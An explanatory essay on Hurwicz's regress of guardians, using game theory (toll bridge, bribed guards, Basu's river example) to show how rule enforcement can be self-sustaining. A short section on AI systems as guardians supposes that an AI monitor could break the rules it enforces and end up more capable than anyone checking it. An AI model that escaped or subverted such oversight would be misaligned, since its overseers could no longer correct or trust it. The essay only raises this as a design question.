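# Who guards the guardians: mechanism design answers to the regress of guardians

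## The regress of guardians and the ways it might end

The regress of guardians is the argument that rule enforcement can never have a firm foundation, because every enforcer needs an enforcer too. A guardian here is any person or system whose job is to make others follow rules, such as a police officer, an auditor, a court, or a program that screens payments. Guardians can break rules themselves, so somebody has to watch them, and somebody has to watch the watchers, with no obvious place to stop. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) brought this old argument to his own field, mechanism design, which studies how to write rules that self-interested people will have reason to follow.

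The usual wording of the question comes from a joke about adultery in Juvenal's *Satire 6*, a Roman tirade against wives from around the early second century. Juvenal imagines old friends advising a husband to lock the door and keep his wife indoors. He replies by asking who will guard the guards, since the wife makes her arrangements with them first. In a longer version of the passage, which an Oxford undergraduate found in a manuscript in 1899 and whose authorship scholars still dispute, the guards keep the wife's secret in return for sex, and can hardly tell anyone because they took part. The guards fail because they strike a bargain with the person they are guarding, which gives them their own reason to keep quiet. Economists call such a side agreement collusion.

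Nearly five centuries earlier, in Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon had taken the opposite view. He and Socrates are discussing the guardians who will defend and rule their ideal city. Socrates says that a guardian is the last person who should get drunk and lose track of where he is. Glaucon agrees, saying it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. His remark relies on the meaning of the word "guardian", since someone who needs looking after is not fit to look after others.

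Hurwicz takes Glaucon to speak for Plato and contrasts this trust with Juvenal's cynicism. That is a little unfair to the *Republic*. Later in the same book, Socrates worries that badly raised watchdogs may attack the sheep like wolves, and when Glaucon insists that the guardians have been educated well, Socrates declines to affirm it. He wants to test candidates from childhood with deception, hardship, fear and pleasure, and to reject those who fail. Those who pass may own only necessities. They eat at a common mess, receive a stipend that leaves no surplus at the end of the year, and must let anyone enter their houses and storerooms. Glaucon's guardian can therefore do without a guard partly because the city has screened him and removed most of what he could gain by misconduct. Socrates says that "we", the founders of an imaginary city, must run the tests, but a real city would still have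 to ask who checks the people running them.

### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the regress looks like this:

1. A rule holds only if a separate enforcer makes people keep it.
2. An enforcer is able to break the rules too.
3. So each enforcer needs another enforcer.
4. The further enforcer is always someone new, never a person already in the chain.
5. The number of guardians is finite.

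If all five lines are true, no rule holds anywhere, because enforcing it would take an endless chain of enforcers, which is impossible. Yet people keep many rules. Hurwicz observes, by "casual empiricism" (what anyone can see without statistics), that enforcement is often imperfect but often good enough. At least one line must therefore be false.

*A Uniform Account of Regress Problems* (Löwenstein 2016) describes regresses of this kind as sets of five claims that cannot all be true. Its main example is the justification of beliefs: some beliefs are justified; each rests on a reason distinct from it; every reason is itself a justified belief; an endless chain of beliefs justifies nothing; a circle of beliefs justifies nothing either. For guardians, the first claim becomes that some rules do hold. A thorough cynic can reject that claim and conclude that nobody ever really enforces anything.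 Anyone else has to find a false claim in the numbered list.

The regress of guardians is troubling partly because the supply of guardians is finite. The natural numbers also form an infinite regress, since each has a successor, but this troubles hardly anyone because there is no reason to think that the numbers run out. Hurwicz adds that letting each guardian watch several people helps only up to a point, since the capacity for watching is also limited. Even an endless supply of guardians might not solve the problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments*, Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. Anne has sugar and nobody is a bag short, yet the sugar seems to have come from nowhere. Honesty would be just as hard to account for in an endless line of guardians,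 each honest only because the next one is watching.

One way to end the regress is to put a trusted person at the top. Such a guardian could break the rules but has no wish to, so premise 3 fails: being able to break the rules does not mean needing an enforcer. Hurwicz believes that such people exist but are rare. They are hard to find because anyone who wants the office for worse reasons will try to look like them.

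The premise before that one fails if the guardian is a physical device, which cannot break the rules. Hurwicz mentions parking lots where spikes slash the tyres of cars that leave by the wrong exit. The spikes cannot be bribed, but someone installed them and someone can presumably switch them off, so the system still depends on trusting the maintenance staff.

Guardians can also watch one another, so the further enforcer need not be someone new, contrary to premise 4. If Ann watches Ben, Ben watches Carl and Carl watches Ann, everyone is watched without a fourth person. The standard objection to circles, as Löwenstein puts it for beliefs, is that nothing in the circle explains where the justification first came from. For guards the worry is practical. Each may do the job because the other two do theirs, but the three could just as well settle into stealing together.

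The remaining possibility is that some rules need no separate enforcer, because everyone involved has reason to keep them (premise 1). Drivers keep to one side of the road mainly because oncoming drivers do, and most still would without traffic police. Economists call such arrangements self-enforcing. They overlap with mutual watching, since one reason to keep a rule is that neighbours will punish a breach.

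### A toll bridge

To find out whether an answer of this kind works, economists write the situation down as a game: a list of players, the strategies open to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of strategies. Take a toll keeper who can hand over the night's money or pocket 10 coins of it, and an inspector who can check the cash box or stay in bed. Checking costs the inspector effort worth 2 coins. A keeper caught stealing gives the money back and pays a fine of 20. The inspector draws the same wage whatever happens. Leaving wages out, the payoffs are these, with the keeper's first:

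| | Inspector checks | Inspector stays in bed |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper is honest | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Keeper steals | −20, −2 | 10, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. This game has one, in which the keeper steals and the inspector stays in bed. With the inspector in bed, the keeper gets 10 coins by stealing and nothing by being honest. Getting up to inspect a thieving keeper would cost the inspector 2 coins and earn nothing. The town now needs a second guardian to watch the inspector.

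The town can respond by changing the mechanism, also called the game form. Hurwicz defines this as the rules of a game without the players' preferences. The rules set who may do what and what physical outcome follows. The fine is part of the mechanism, but the inspector's dislike of cold nights is a preference, which the council cannot change. If the council offered the inspector a bounty of 5 coins for each theft detected, staying in bed would no longer be the best reply to theft. But if the keeper then became honest, the inspector would earn nothing by checking and would stop, and the keeper would go back to stealing.

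In the new game's only equilibrium, both players choose at random. If the keeper steals with probability *p*, a check earns the inspector 5*p* − 2 on average, which is zero at *p* = 0.4. If the inspector checks with probability *q*, theft earns the keeper 10(1 − *q*) − 20*q* on average, which is zero at *q* = 1/3. The bounty therefore cuts theft by more than half but cannot end it, and the keeper still steals on two nights in five while the inspector checks on one in three.

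The regress would end if the inspector could commit, which means binding oneself now to an action one will later wish to avoid. If the inspector were bound to check on slightly more than a third of nights, whatever the keeper did, theft would be unprofitable on average. The keeper would stop stealing, and every check after that would waste 2 coins. The inspector would then want to break the promise, so somebody would have to enforce it.

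The keeper and the inspector both present what economists call moral hazard, the problem of motivating someone whose actions others cannot fully observe. Plans that overcome it are called incentive compatible. Roger Myerson, who shared the 2007 prize with Hurwicz and Eric Maskin, defines the term in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007) by imagining a trustworthy mediator who hears everyone's private information in confidence and then tells each person in confidence what to do. A plan is incentive compatible if it is an equilibrium for everyone to be honest with the mediator and obey the instructions. A plan in which the keeper hands over everything and the inspector checks every night fails this test, with or without the bounty.

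Making good conduct worthwhile can be expensive, as Myerson shows in an example with a manager instead of a toll keeper. A project needs 100 in capital and returns 240 if it succeeds. It succeeds half the time under a diligent manager. A manager who abuses the position cuts the chance of success to a quarter and gains private benefits worth 30, and nobody can observe the abuse. If the manager has nothing to forfeit, diligence is worthwhile only when the reward for success is at least 120, because the additional one-quarter chance of earning it must make up for the 30 in lost benefits. That reward costs 60 on average, but a well-run project earns only 20 on average before the manager is paid, so the investors lose 40. They break even only if the manager puts up 40 of personal assets and loses them when the project fails. A society that knew its manager was honest could fund the project and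 keep the 20, but a society that has to pay for honesty may do better not to fund it.

Repeated interaction can partly replace money as an incentive. In a repeated game, the same players meet many times and can base their actions on what happened before. Suppose that thefts from the toll box always come to light by morning, that the town dismisses thieves, and that the job pays 3 coins a night more than the keeper could earn elsewhere. A theft then brings the keeper 10 coins once but costs 3 coins on every later night. Let δ, which measures the keeper's patience, be the value today of a coin that arrives tomorrow. Even without an inspector, the keeper does at least as well by staying honest if 3δ/(1 − δ) is at least 10, which requires a δ of at least 10/13, or about 0.77.

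The keeper still has to believe that the town will dismiss thieves. The town may also act because of future consequences, since a council that keeps employing a known thief might lose the next election. Each punishment then depends on a later one instead of on another enforcer, so a few people can keep the system going among themselves as long as nobody knows which meeting will be the last.

### Why economists took enforcement for granted

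Mechanism design works backwards from the outcome a society wants to rules under which self-interested people will bring it about. In *Speed read*, a short introduction on the Nobel Prize's website, Smith calls it the art of producing institutions that align individual incentives with social goals. The field grew out of a mid-century dispute over socialist planning and markets, in which Friedrich Hayek argued that economic institutions serve to communicate what scattered individuals know. Its theorists therefore concentrated on information and mostly assumed that somebody would carry out the rules.

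They also had an argument for the assumption. Nobody gains by departing alone from a Nash equilibrium, so an equilibrium seemed self-enforcing. The toll bridge example shows the gap in this reasoning, because two players can gain by departing together. A keeper who means to steal 10 coins can offer the inspector 5 to stay in bed. The inspector would have netted only 3 from the arrest, so both gain. The table doesn't include bribery, and Hurwicz built his own answer on the difference between the game the rules describe and the game people actually play.

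### AI systems as guardians

Hurwicz's examples of guardians are people: judges, mayors, supervisors, and voters. AI systems now do some of this work. Banks use them to flag suspicious payments, online platforms to find forbidden posts, and AI companies to check on other AI systems.

An AI guardian, like the spikes in the parking lot, draws no salary and has no relatives to enrich. But like the inspector, it decides what to do case by case, and its makers cannot fully observe why. It is therefore unclear whether it escapes the premise that an enforcer can break the rules. The question becomes more pressing if governments or companies let AI systems decide as well as watch, because the last guardian in the chain might then be more capable than anyone left to check it. Every remedy at the toll bridge also relied on something the keeper or the inspector wanted, whether coins or a job. A designer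 who hopes to use the same remedies on an AI system has to know what it wants and be able to withhold it.

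## Hurwicz on written rules and the game people actually play

At 90, Leonid Hurwicz told the magazine Twin Cities Business that economics has two kinds of games. In one, players use only legal moves. In the other, which he called the true game, they also use illegal moves, as people do in real life. Whoever writes the rules should therefore expect players to try to cheat.

Hurwicz spent the last twenty years of his life trying to model institutions formally and left the work unfinished, according to the front matter for *Part II Mechanisms and Institutions* (2022) in *The Collected Papers of Leonid Hurwicz*. His short chapter *Implementation and Enforcement* appeared in *Political Economy*, a conference volume (Barnett, Schofield and Hinich 1993). In *Institutions as Families of Game Forms* (1996), he set out what he took an institution to be. In 1998 he wrote the first version of *But Who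 Will Guard the Guardians?*, which he revised for the Nobel lecture.

### Rules without preferences

Game theorists often describe an institution as a game, and reforming it as changing the game people play. Myerson (2009) explains in *Fundamental theory of institutions* that Hurwicz preferred to think of an institution as a game form, since people do not normally count anyone's preferences as part of an institution.

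A game form has an outcome function instead of payoffs, which gives the physical result of every combination of strategies. In Hurwicz's example, the American presidential election of 2000, the outcome was George W. Bush's victory and the payoffs were how people felt about it. Let *g*(*c*) be the outcome when the players choose the strategies *c*, and let *u*ᵢ measure how much player *i* likes each outcome. Player *i*'s payoff is then *u*ᵢ(*g*(*c*)). Legislators can change the permitted strategies and *g*, but not *u*ᵢ, so they can affect payoffs only by changing what happens to people.

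In the 1996 paper, an institution is a family of game forms. Majority voting, for example, has a different game form for each number of voters, but it is natural to call it one institution.

A rule can forbid a strategy without making it impossible. Hurwicz therefore adds to each player's legal strategies all the illegal ones that the player could carry out. The outcome function must also cover these illegal strategies, because a theft or a forged ballot has consequences whether or not the rules provide for it. The resulting larger game, the "true game", gives the same payoffs as the legal game as long as everyone keeps to legal strategies.

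Myerson illustrates the relationship with chess. Either player could reach across the board and grab the other's king. The rules of chess specify no outcome for that move, but it has consequences outside chess, since few people want to play again with someone who behaves like this. Players keep to the rules of chess because of such consequences in the larger game around it.

### Why an equilibrium does not enforce itself

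Hurwicz's lecture approaches enforcement through a dispute over public goods, such as street lighting, which people can enjoy without paying. Under the Lindahl solution, each person pays according to how much they say the good is worth to them. In the 1950s Paul Samuelson pointed out that people would gain by understating its value, and conjectured that every decentralised scheme would have the same problem. Theodore Groves and John Ledyard seemed to prove him wrong in 1977. In the simplest version of their mechanism, each participant names a number within certain limits. Nobody has to report their preferences, so nobody can misreport them, and with three or more participants the Nash equilibria are efficient.

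That result applies to people who follow the rules of the mechanism. Once everyone has named a number, somebody still has to collect the money, and a participant might refuse to pay. Hurwicz replied that economists who thought a Nash equilibrium enforces itself had compared the equilibrium strategy only with other legal strategies. A player who cannot gain by naming a different number may still gain by breaking the rules, for example by hiding from the tax collector.

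An example with invented numbers shows how little the usual argument proves. An official earns 10 by doing the job honestly and 16 by taking a bribe, but loses 20 if a guard reports the bribe. If the guard reports half of all bribes, taking one is worth 16 − (0.5 × 20) = 6 on average, which is less than 10, so the official stays honest. Any reporting rate above 30% is enough.

Now suppose that reporting costs the guard 1, in paperwork and bad feeling, and earns nothing. Leaving out the guard's wage, the true game has these payoffs, with the official's first:

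| | Guard reports bribes | Guard stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Official is honest | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| Official takes a bribe | −4, −1 | 16, 0 |

The rules require the official to be honest and the guard to report bribes. In the legal game each therefore has only one strategy, so the pair is trivially a Nash equilibrium. In the true game, a guard who discovers a bribe does better by staying silent. The official can work this out, so the bribe is worth 16 again.

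Honesty and reporting are technically still a Nash equilibrium of the true game, because a guard who faces an honest official never has to bear the burden of reporting. But the equilibrium depends on a threat that the guard would not want to carry out. For enforcement to work, the guard must be willing to report when someone actually breaks the rule.

### Money, information and agencies

Rules can also fail when nobody cheats. *On the Notion of Social Institutions* (Carmona, 2002), part of a doctoral thesis that Hurwicz helped to supervise, says the 1996 paper had already argued that the results an outcome function specifies must also be "delivered". A market, for example, needs ways to pass on information and to move goods and money. Hurwicz called all of this work "genuine implementation".

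His main example in the lecture is Social Security, the American public pension system. Legislation can specify who receives payments and how the amounts depend on past income. An agency then has to check whether each applicant qualifies, calculate the payment and collect the funds. Hurwicz counts implementation as genuine only if the law authorises the institution and there is enough money and information to run it. He notes that one of his fellow laureates uses a narrower definition with fewer requirements. Enforcement is only part of implementation. For example, paying poor families to keep their children healthy helps to implement a policy, but it isn't enforcement.

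For Hurwicz, implementation succeeds when the equilibrium outcomes of the true game match those of the game the legislators wanted. This standard is hard to meet, partly because the agencies that administer the rules add players to the game. A clerk who checks pension claims can approve a false one for a friend, and the clerk's supervisor can ignore it. A rule that needs a large administration therefore needs more guardians.

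### The test of successful enforcement

Hurwicz says that enforcement succeeds when the outcomes of the true game make illegal strategies less attractive than legal ones. His strong version of this test uses the idea of dominance. One strategy dominates another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. The strong test requires that, for every player and every illegal strategy *d*, there be a legal strategy *c* with

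*U*ᵢ(*c*, *s*) > *U*ᵢ(*d*, *s*)

for every combination *s* of strategies, legal or illegal, that the other players might choose. Here *U*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff in the true game. A milder form replaces "greater than" with "at least as great as", so that a player merely loses nothing by staying within the law.

The official and the guard fail this test. The official does better by being honest if the guard reports bribes, but gains 6 more from bribery than from honesty if the guard stays silent.

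Paying the guard does not repair the failure. If the town offers a reward of 3 for each report, reporting earns the guard 2 after costs. The guard will now report and the official will stay honest, as long as the official does not buy the guard off. But dishonesty would still earn the official 16 if the guard kept quiet, and dominance requires honesty to be the official's best choice whatever the guard does, however foolish. The arrangement therefore fails the strong test even while everyone obeys the rules. The same will happen wherever someone would gain from a crime if it went unpunished and the punishment depends on another person's choice, which covers nearly all policing.

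Hurwicz wants something weaker because, he says, a person who normally obeys the law may no longer find it advantageous to do so if everyone else is acting illegally. A building firm that would never bribe an inspector in an honest town may start doing so in a corrupt one, where its rivals have bought every permit. It would be odd to count the firm's behavior in the corrupt town as a failure of enforcement in the honest one.

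The strong test appears in Myerson's account of the 1998 paper, and the doubt about it appears in his account of the published lecture, so Hurwicz seems to have moved away from the test in the last decade of his life. He did not say exactly what should replace it. Myerson proposes requiring only that legal strategies be best for each player when all the others are expected to obey the law too. This weaker test can show that an honest town will stay honest, but not that a town whose guards are already corrupt, as Juvenal's were, will reform.

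### Ways to stop the chain

Hurwicz offers several ways enforcement might succeed without an endless line of guardians. The simplest is to use physical devices, which he thinks are perhaps the least important. Besides the spikes in parking lots, he mentions that some tribes in what is now Washington state once punished offenders by leaving them without a boat on an island too far out to swim back.

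Such a device can pass the strong test, because a driver who leaves by the wrong exit ruins the tyres whatever anyone else does. But it has to detect the offence. Spikes respond to the direction a car is moving, whereas a bribe may look just like a gift or a consulting fee. The island also depends on people more than it first seems to, because somebody has to row the offender out and his relatives must not bring him back.

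Guards can sometimes prevent an offence in a similar way, for instance by locking a safe, though this still relies on a guard to lock it. Trockel and Haake start from Hurwicz's definition of successful enforcement and connect it with the generalised games that Gerard Debreu introduced in 1952, in which the actions available to one player can depend on what the others choose.

Hurwicz puts more weight on people he calls intervenors. An intervenor sympathises with the rules and has the means, such as power, money, charisma or the respect of the population, to make lower-level guardians behave. The lecture's main example is judges who honestly try to apply the constitution as they understand it. In MPR News' *Leonid Hurwicz explained* (2007), his relative Maxim Hurwicz says intervenors are real people and that Leonid's contribution was to name them and include them in economics.

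Unlike other players in the model, an intervenor must have preferences that rule out breaking the rules personally and strategies that include ways of influencing others. Ordinary decency is not enough to meet the condition on preferences. Suppose that the guard in the example receives no reward but gets satisfaction worth 3 from reporting a bribe. After the cost of 1, reporting is worth 2, so the guard will report if left alone. But the official gains 6 by being corrupt and could agree beforehand to pay the guard 4 for silence, which would leave both better off. To refuse every bribe the official could profitably offer, the guard would have to get satisfaction worth at least 7 from reporting, and an official with more to gain could offer more. Hurwicz avoids this problem by assuming that an intervenor will not break the rules at any price.

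Carmona's example of two farmers on an island has an even more convenient guardian. The farmers alternate days of good weather, and the one with good weather produces three loaves of bread. Each farmer's satisfaction is the square root of the number of loaves he eats. A farmer living alone eats three loaves one day and none the next, for an average satisfaction of about 0.87 a day. If the farmers share the bread and give one loaf a day to a guardian who enforces the sharing, each eats one loaf every day and has a satisfaction of 1. The guardian is strong enough to take all the bread or even kill the farmers, but Carmona assumes that he wants only to eat something every day, and acknowledges that this makes him easier to guard. If he wanted more bread, the farmers might be better off living alone.

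Giving intervenors power is also risky if the wrong person gets it. A chief of police who can dismiss corrupt officers can dismiss honest ones too, or demand a share of what the corrupt ones collect.

Enforcement may also succeed without intervenors. Suppose the police and their supervisors are corrupt, but the supervisors are elected. Voters suffer from the bad policing and can vote the supervisors out, so supervisors who want to keep their jobs have a reason to make the police behave. The voters are then the highest guardians, although they are also ordinary citizens whom the police are supposed to protect and control.

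How well this works depends on what voters can find out. If a supervisor receives 2 for ignoring bribes and values another term in office at 8, the supervisor will act against the police only if the chance that voters discover the truth and respond is above one in four. Finding out takes effort, and a single vote rarely decides an election, so each citizen is much like the guard who loses 1 by reporting a bribe and gets nothing in return. Clean government is itself a public good, so voters have the reason Samuelson identified to leave the work to others. Hurwicz takes the removal of corrupt officials as a sign that Samuelson's wider conjecture may be wrong, but he leaves the question open, and the example cannot settle it without some account of why voters take the trouble to become what he calls an "aroused public".

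He also assumes that people can vote freely. But someone has to count the ballots and keep the police from intimidating voters, and those people are guardians too. So a society also has to enforce free elections, though they may well be easier to protect than honest policing, since many people watch them at once and rival parties have a strong interest in exposing fraud.

Majorities do not always side with the rules either. *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change* describes how the parliamentary speakers Brand, in Britain, and Reed, in the United States, knowingly broke the rules and escaped punishment because legislative majorities backed them. It also describes how the Roman general Sulla, exasperated with the Senate's interference in his war against Mithridates, marched an army into Rome, which long tradition forbade. He exiled, imprisoned or killed many thousands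 of his opponents and their families. Voters can remove an official only if the official will leave after losing, and Sulla's true game included the option of using his army to resist removal.

Ambition can give officials some of the same incentives as elections. Hurwicz tells of an agency whose members took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage on to their own supervisors, extending Juvenal's bargain upwards. Higher judicial officials eventually set up a sting operation that led to the arrest and prosecution of the corrupt members. These officials were not elected, but Hurwicz concludes that they probably acted out of self-interest, since the case advanced their careers and protected them from blame for the corruption. He also suggests that a judge who hopes to become attorney general, or a mayor who hopes to become governor, may behave well for that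 reason.

The story shows that a chain of corrupt guardians can end, but it is weaker evidence about why. Hurwicz infers the officials' motives from the benefits they received. Honest officials would have run the same sting and received the same promotions, so the case fits intervenors about as well as careerists. If self-interest explains the sting, the money must not have reached the officials who planned it, or must have been worth less to them than promotion. Someone above them also had to reward exposing corruption. In a government that promotes people for protecting their superiors, the same ambition would have led these officials to leave the agency alone.

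Hurwicz also mentions a circle of three guards who watch one another, on the condition that watching actually succeeds in making people truthful.

### A modest conclusion and two objections

Hurwicz concludes that enforcement is sometimes possible, even without intervenors. He does not claim that any of these arrangements must work, and he accepts that an endless regress of dishonest guardians is logically possible. Juvenal's cynicism is therefore wrong as a general rule, although it may be right about particular places.

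Whether a law can be enforced depends partly on what people want, because the equilibria of the true game change with the players' preferences. The same law may therefore be enforceable in one society and not in another. Hurwicz suggests Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol between 1920 and 1933, as a likely case of failure. His own remedies would have struggled with it, because better rules for the police would not have changed people's preferences. Voters who wanted to drink had little reason to remove a sheriff who ignored a bar, and a sting on a popular bar might not have helped anyone's career.

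Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018), in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, point out that this framework is hard to apply to large institutions in practice. The delegates who wrote the United States Constitution agreed that the central government needed taxes to pay for an army. Earlier central authorities had relied on voluntary contributions from the states and were severely weakened by free riding. But much of the delegates' argument was about what particular rules would lead to, rather than which results they preferred. Nobody could list everything that future presidents, legislators and states might do, or predict the results.

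Hurwicz's test compares legal strategies with every feasible illegal one. A designer who cannot list all the illegal strategies can still usefully check the known ways of cheating, but enforcement may still fail even if the rules pass that check. The problem is greater for a constitution than for a parking lot, because the people under a constitution have more time and better reasons to look for a move its authors missed.

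Carmona raises a different objection, that the outcome function leaves out the people who enforce the rules. It can lead from theft to prison in one step, but in reality police officers, judges and jailers all have to choose to act. Carmona would model the whole society as a single game that goes on forever, with the enforcers among its players, so that the model includes their incentives along with everyone else's. A legal code is then the family of strategies in which people respond to each forbidden action with the punishment the code attaches to it. The code can last only if at least one of these strategies is an equilibrium.

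Hurwicz did not fully accept this. He told Carmona that the two approaches reflect different ideas of where institutions come from. An endlessly repeated game suits rules that develop among the people who live by them, whereas mechanism design treats rules as coming from outside, or from a sequence of games between different groups.

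## Institutions as self-enforcing equilibria

Carmona wanted the model to include police officers, judges and jailers who make choices like everyone else. Several economists have built theories of law on the same idea. If enforcers are players, they will carry out a law only when doing so is their best choice, given what they expect others to do. A law therefore works only if obeying it and enforcing it together form an equilibrium of the game that people are already playing.

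Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, uses the example of a German driver in *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018), a lecture that shares its title with his book. In 1970 the autobahns had no speed limit, and the driver went at 120 kilometres an hour. In 1973 Germany responded to the oil crisis with a limit of 100, and the driver slowed to 100. The problem is to explain why the driver slowed down when the new law was only ink on paper.

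Economists usually model a law as adding a fine. A firm opens a coal mine if its revenue *R* exceeds its cost *C*. If a new law bans mining, and the firm has a probability *p* of paying a fine *F*, it will mine only if *R* − *C* − *pF* is still above zero. But an official has to enforce the ban, and the formula leaves out the official's reasons for doing so.

### Adding the official to the game

Basu's own example has two citizens and an official. To picture it, let the citizens own factories on the same river. Each can treat the factory's waste (A) or dump it (B), while the official can leave them alone (L) or fine anyone who dumps (R). All three choose at the same time. The payoffs go to the first owner, the second owner and the official, in that order:

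| | Official leaves them alone (L) | Official fines dumping (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Both treat waste (A, A) | 7, 7, 0 | 7, 7, 1 |
| Only the second dumps (A, B) | 1, 8, 2 | 1, 6, 1 |
| Only the first dumps (B, A) | 8, 1, 2 | 6, 1, 1 |
| Both dump (B, B) | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |

Without fines, each owner gains 1 by dumping, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither dumped. The fine of 2 for dumping makes treating the waste better by 1.

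Suppose everyone expects both owners to treat their waste and the official to fine dumping. An owner who dumps then gets 6 instead of 7, and an official who leaves the owners alone gets 0 instead of 1. Now suppose everyone expects dumping and no fines. An owner who treats waste then gets 1 instead of 2, and an official who imposes fines also gets 1 instead of 2. Both (A, A, R) and (B, B, L) are therefore strict Nash equilibria, in which anyone who changes only their own action does worse.

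A law against dumping doesn't change any number in the table, but it can still clean up the river if it changes what people expect. An owner does better by treating waste whenever the chance of a fine is above one half, and the official does better by choosing fines whenever the chance that both owners comply is above one half. In Basu's theory, laws work by changing such beliefs, and any behavior that occurs under a law was also possible without it.

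In a review of Basu's book, Odorović (2020) objects that the official has no clear reason to enforce anything, and the payoffs in the table support this objection. Once somebody dumps, the official gets 2 by doing nothing and only 1 by imposing a fine. The clean equilibrium exists only because the official must choose without knowing what the owners have done. If the official could look at the river first, an owner could dump, expect no fine and collect 8. Both owners would know this, so only the dumping equilibrium would remain.

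Odorović adds that if officials enforce the law because they fear their superiors, the penalty for doing nothing should appear in their payoffs, and she doubts that this penalty could exist without the law. Basu's book partly deals with this by adding a later game between the police officer and a magistrate. As an invented example of how this can help, suppose the two must work together afterwards, and each gains 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both refuse, and nothing if only one cooperates. Mutual cooperation and mutual refusal are then both equilibria.

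If the magistrate refuses to cooperate with an official who has let a dumper off, and the official expects this, fining a dumper is worth 1 + 3 = 4 to the official and letting the dumper off is worth 2 + 1 = 3. The official therefore imposes the fine, even after seeing the river. In a town where the magistrate cooperates regardless, letting the dumper off is worth 2 + 3 = 5, so the official does nothing. The two towns have the same payoffs and differ only in what the magistrate responds to, which a law can change.

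No third guardian has to watch the magistrate, because refusing is the magistrate's best reply to an official who also refuses. But after a lapse, both would gain by agreeing to forget it and cooperate, so the threat works only if they cannot make such a bargain.

### Best replies that stay within the law

Myerson puts his weaker alternative to Hurwicz's strong test into a formula. Let *C*ᵢ be the legal strategies of player *i*, and let *D*ᵢ be the larger set of everything the player could do in the true game. The legal game is enforceable if, for every player *i*, every combination *c*₋ᵢ of legal strategies by the others and every illegal strategy *d* in *D*ᵢ, the player has some legal strategy *c* with

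*U*ᵢ(*c*, *c*₋ᵢ) > *U*ᵢ(*d*, *c*₋ᵢ).

If everyone else obeys the law, each player's best replies are legal too. Game theorists call a set of strategies with this property a curb set, short for "closed under rational behavior". Basu and Jörgen Weibull introduced the concept in 1991.

Unlike Hurwicz's test, this definition covers only what the others may legally do, and allows the player to choose a different legal reply to each possibility.

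The clean outcome on the river meets Myerson's definition. If the law requires A from each owner and R from the official, each person's only best reply is to obey when the others do. Dumping without fines also meets the definition, because every strict equilibrium is a curb set. Neither outcome passes Hurwicz's test, because whether an owner does better by dumping depends on what the official does.

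Curb sets can also contain many strategies for each player, which suits real laws better because a constitution normally rules out some actions and leaves people to choose among the rest. In *Conventions, Morals and Strategy* (2021), Basu therefore proposes treating a constitution as a set of permitted strategies for each person.

When the law allows several strategies, uncertainty about which one other law-abiding people will choose can make breaking the law more profitable. Suppose a town may legally hold its fair in rainy April or sunny July, and a trader may legally stock umbrellas or sunshades. The right stock earns 3, the wrong stock earns nothing, and smuggled spirits earn 2 in either month. A trader who knows the month will obey the law. But if both months are equally likely, either legal stock earns only 1.5 on average, so smuggling pays better. Myerson's formula covers only definite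 choices by the others, so this law would be enforceable under it. The usual definition of a curb set, as stated in *Tenable strategy blocks and settled equilibria* (Myerson and Weibull, 2015), also covers random choices, and the law doesn't meet it.

The definition can also be too strict. The guard in the earlier example receives 3 for reporting a bribe and spends 1 on the paperwork. When the official is honest, there is nothing to report, so the guard earns the same whether planning to report or to stay silent. Silence is therefore also a best reply to honesty, so honesty with reporting is not a curb set. Basu's table avoids this tie by giving the official 1 for standing ready to fine when nobody dumps and 0 for not standing ready, but it does not show where the extra 1 comes from.

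Myerson and Weibull respond to problems of this kind with a weaker standard called tenability. Roughly, nobody should gain by leaving the conventional strategies when the others are very likely, but not certain, to keep to them. When the reward for reporting is 3, a guard who expects an occasional bribe does better by planning to report, so honesty and reporting pass. Without the reward, each report leaves the guard worse off by 1, so honesty and reporting fail. Tenability therefore separates a threat the guard would carry out from one that is merely never tested.

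### Custom, focal points and authority

A large true game can contain many curb sets, so many different institutions may be enforceable in the same country. Myerson thinks a theory of institutions should allow this, because custom and ideas of legitimacy could have no effect if economic conditions left only one possible outcome. His example is the American constitution, a piece of parchment in a museum. Anyone could write other rules on a bigger piece of parchment and start acting on them. People who accept the existing constitution would punish this as treason, but what counts as treason depends on which parchment people accept.

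Thomas Schelling used the term focal point in 1960 for an equilibrium that people settle on because each expects the others to. In *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, Myerson illustrates it with strangers who sit in a circle wearing name tags. Each writes one name. If all the names match, everyone gets $100 and the person named gets $200. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. Just before they write, someone puts a shiny crown on one player's head. The crown changes no payoffs, yet they may well all write that player's name. In a culture where leaders carry a special staff, they might instead name a player holding a staff.

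A focal point can only select among equilibria. If the players instead received $100 every time anyone wrote their own name, they would all write their own, and the crown would make no difference. Similarly, a law makes no difference if it requires officials to do something they will always regret.

Myerson also considers Basu's question of why a visitor to a city pays the taxi driver after getting out. The threat of a fight is not enough to explain it, because the driver could equally start a fight with a pedestrian who never took the taxi. Myerson supposes that $20 has fallen on the ground between the two people. Each can claim it or walk away, and both suffer if both claim it. In one equilibrium the driver takes the money, and in another the driver leaves it. A shared idea of what is due can therefore lead to the first equilibrium when the other person is a passenger and the second when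 the other person is a pedestrian. Adding a police officer would not simplify the explanation, since one would then have to explain why officers arrest passengers who refuse to pay but not pedestrians. Without any shared idea, the two may end up in an equilibrium in which they argue until one of them gives up at a random time. If each minute costs both of them $1, the argument lasts nearly ten minutes on average and uses up everything they could have expected to gain.

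*Laws and Authority* (Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite, 2016) applies the same reasoning to society as a whole, modeled as a "Game of Life" that includes everyone and everything anyone can do. Passing a law doesn't change what people can physically do or the physical results of their actions. If people care only about those results and the law gives them no new information, the game has the same Nash equilibria before and after. People could pay 12.27% of their income in tax without any tax law, if collectors, judges and jailers all acted as though one existed.

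Practice sometimes differs from the law. After the United States took California from Mexico, people there kept applying Mexican law for a long time. Connecticut banned the sale and use of contraceptives, but shops sold them openly and no official intervened.

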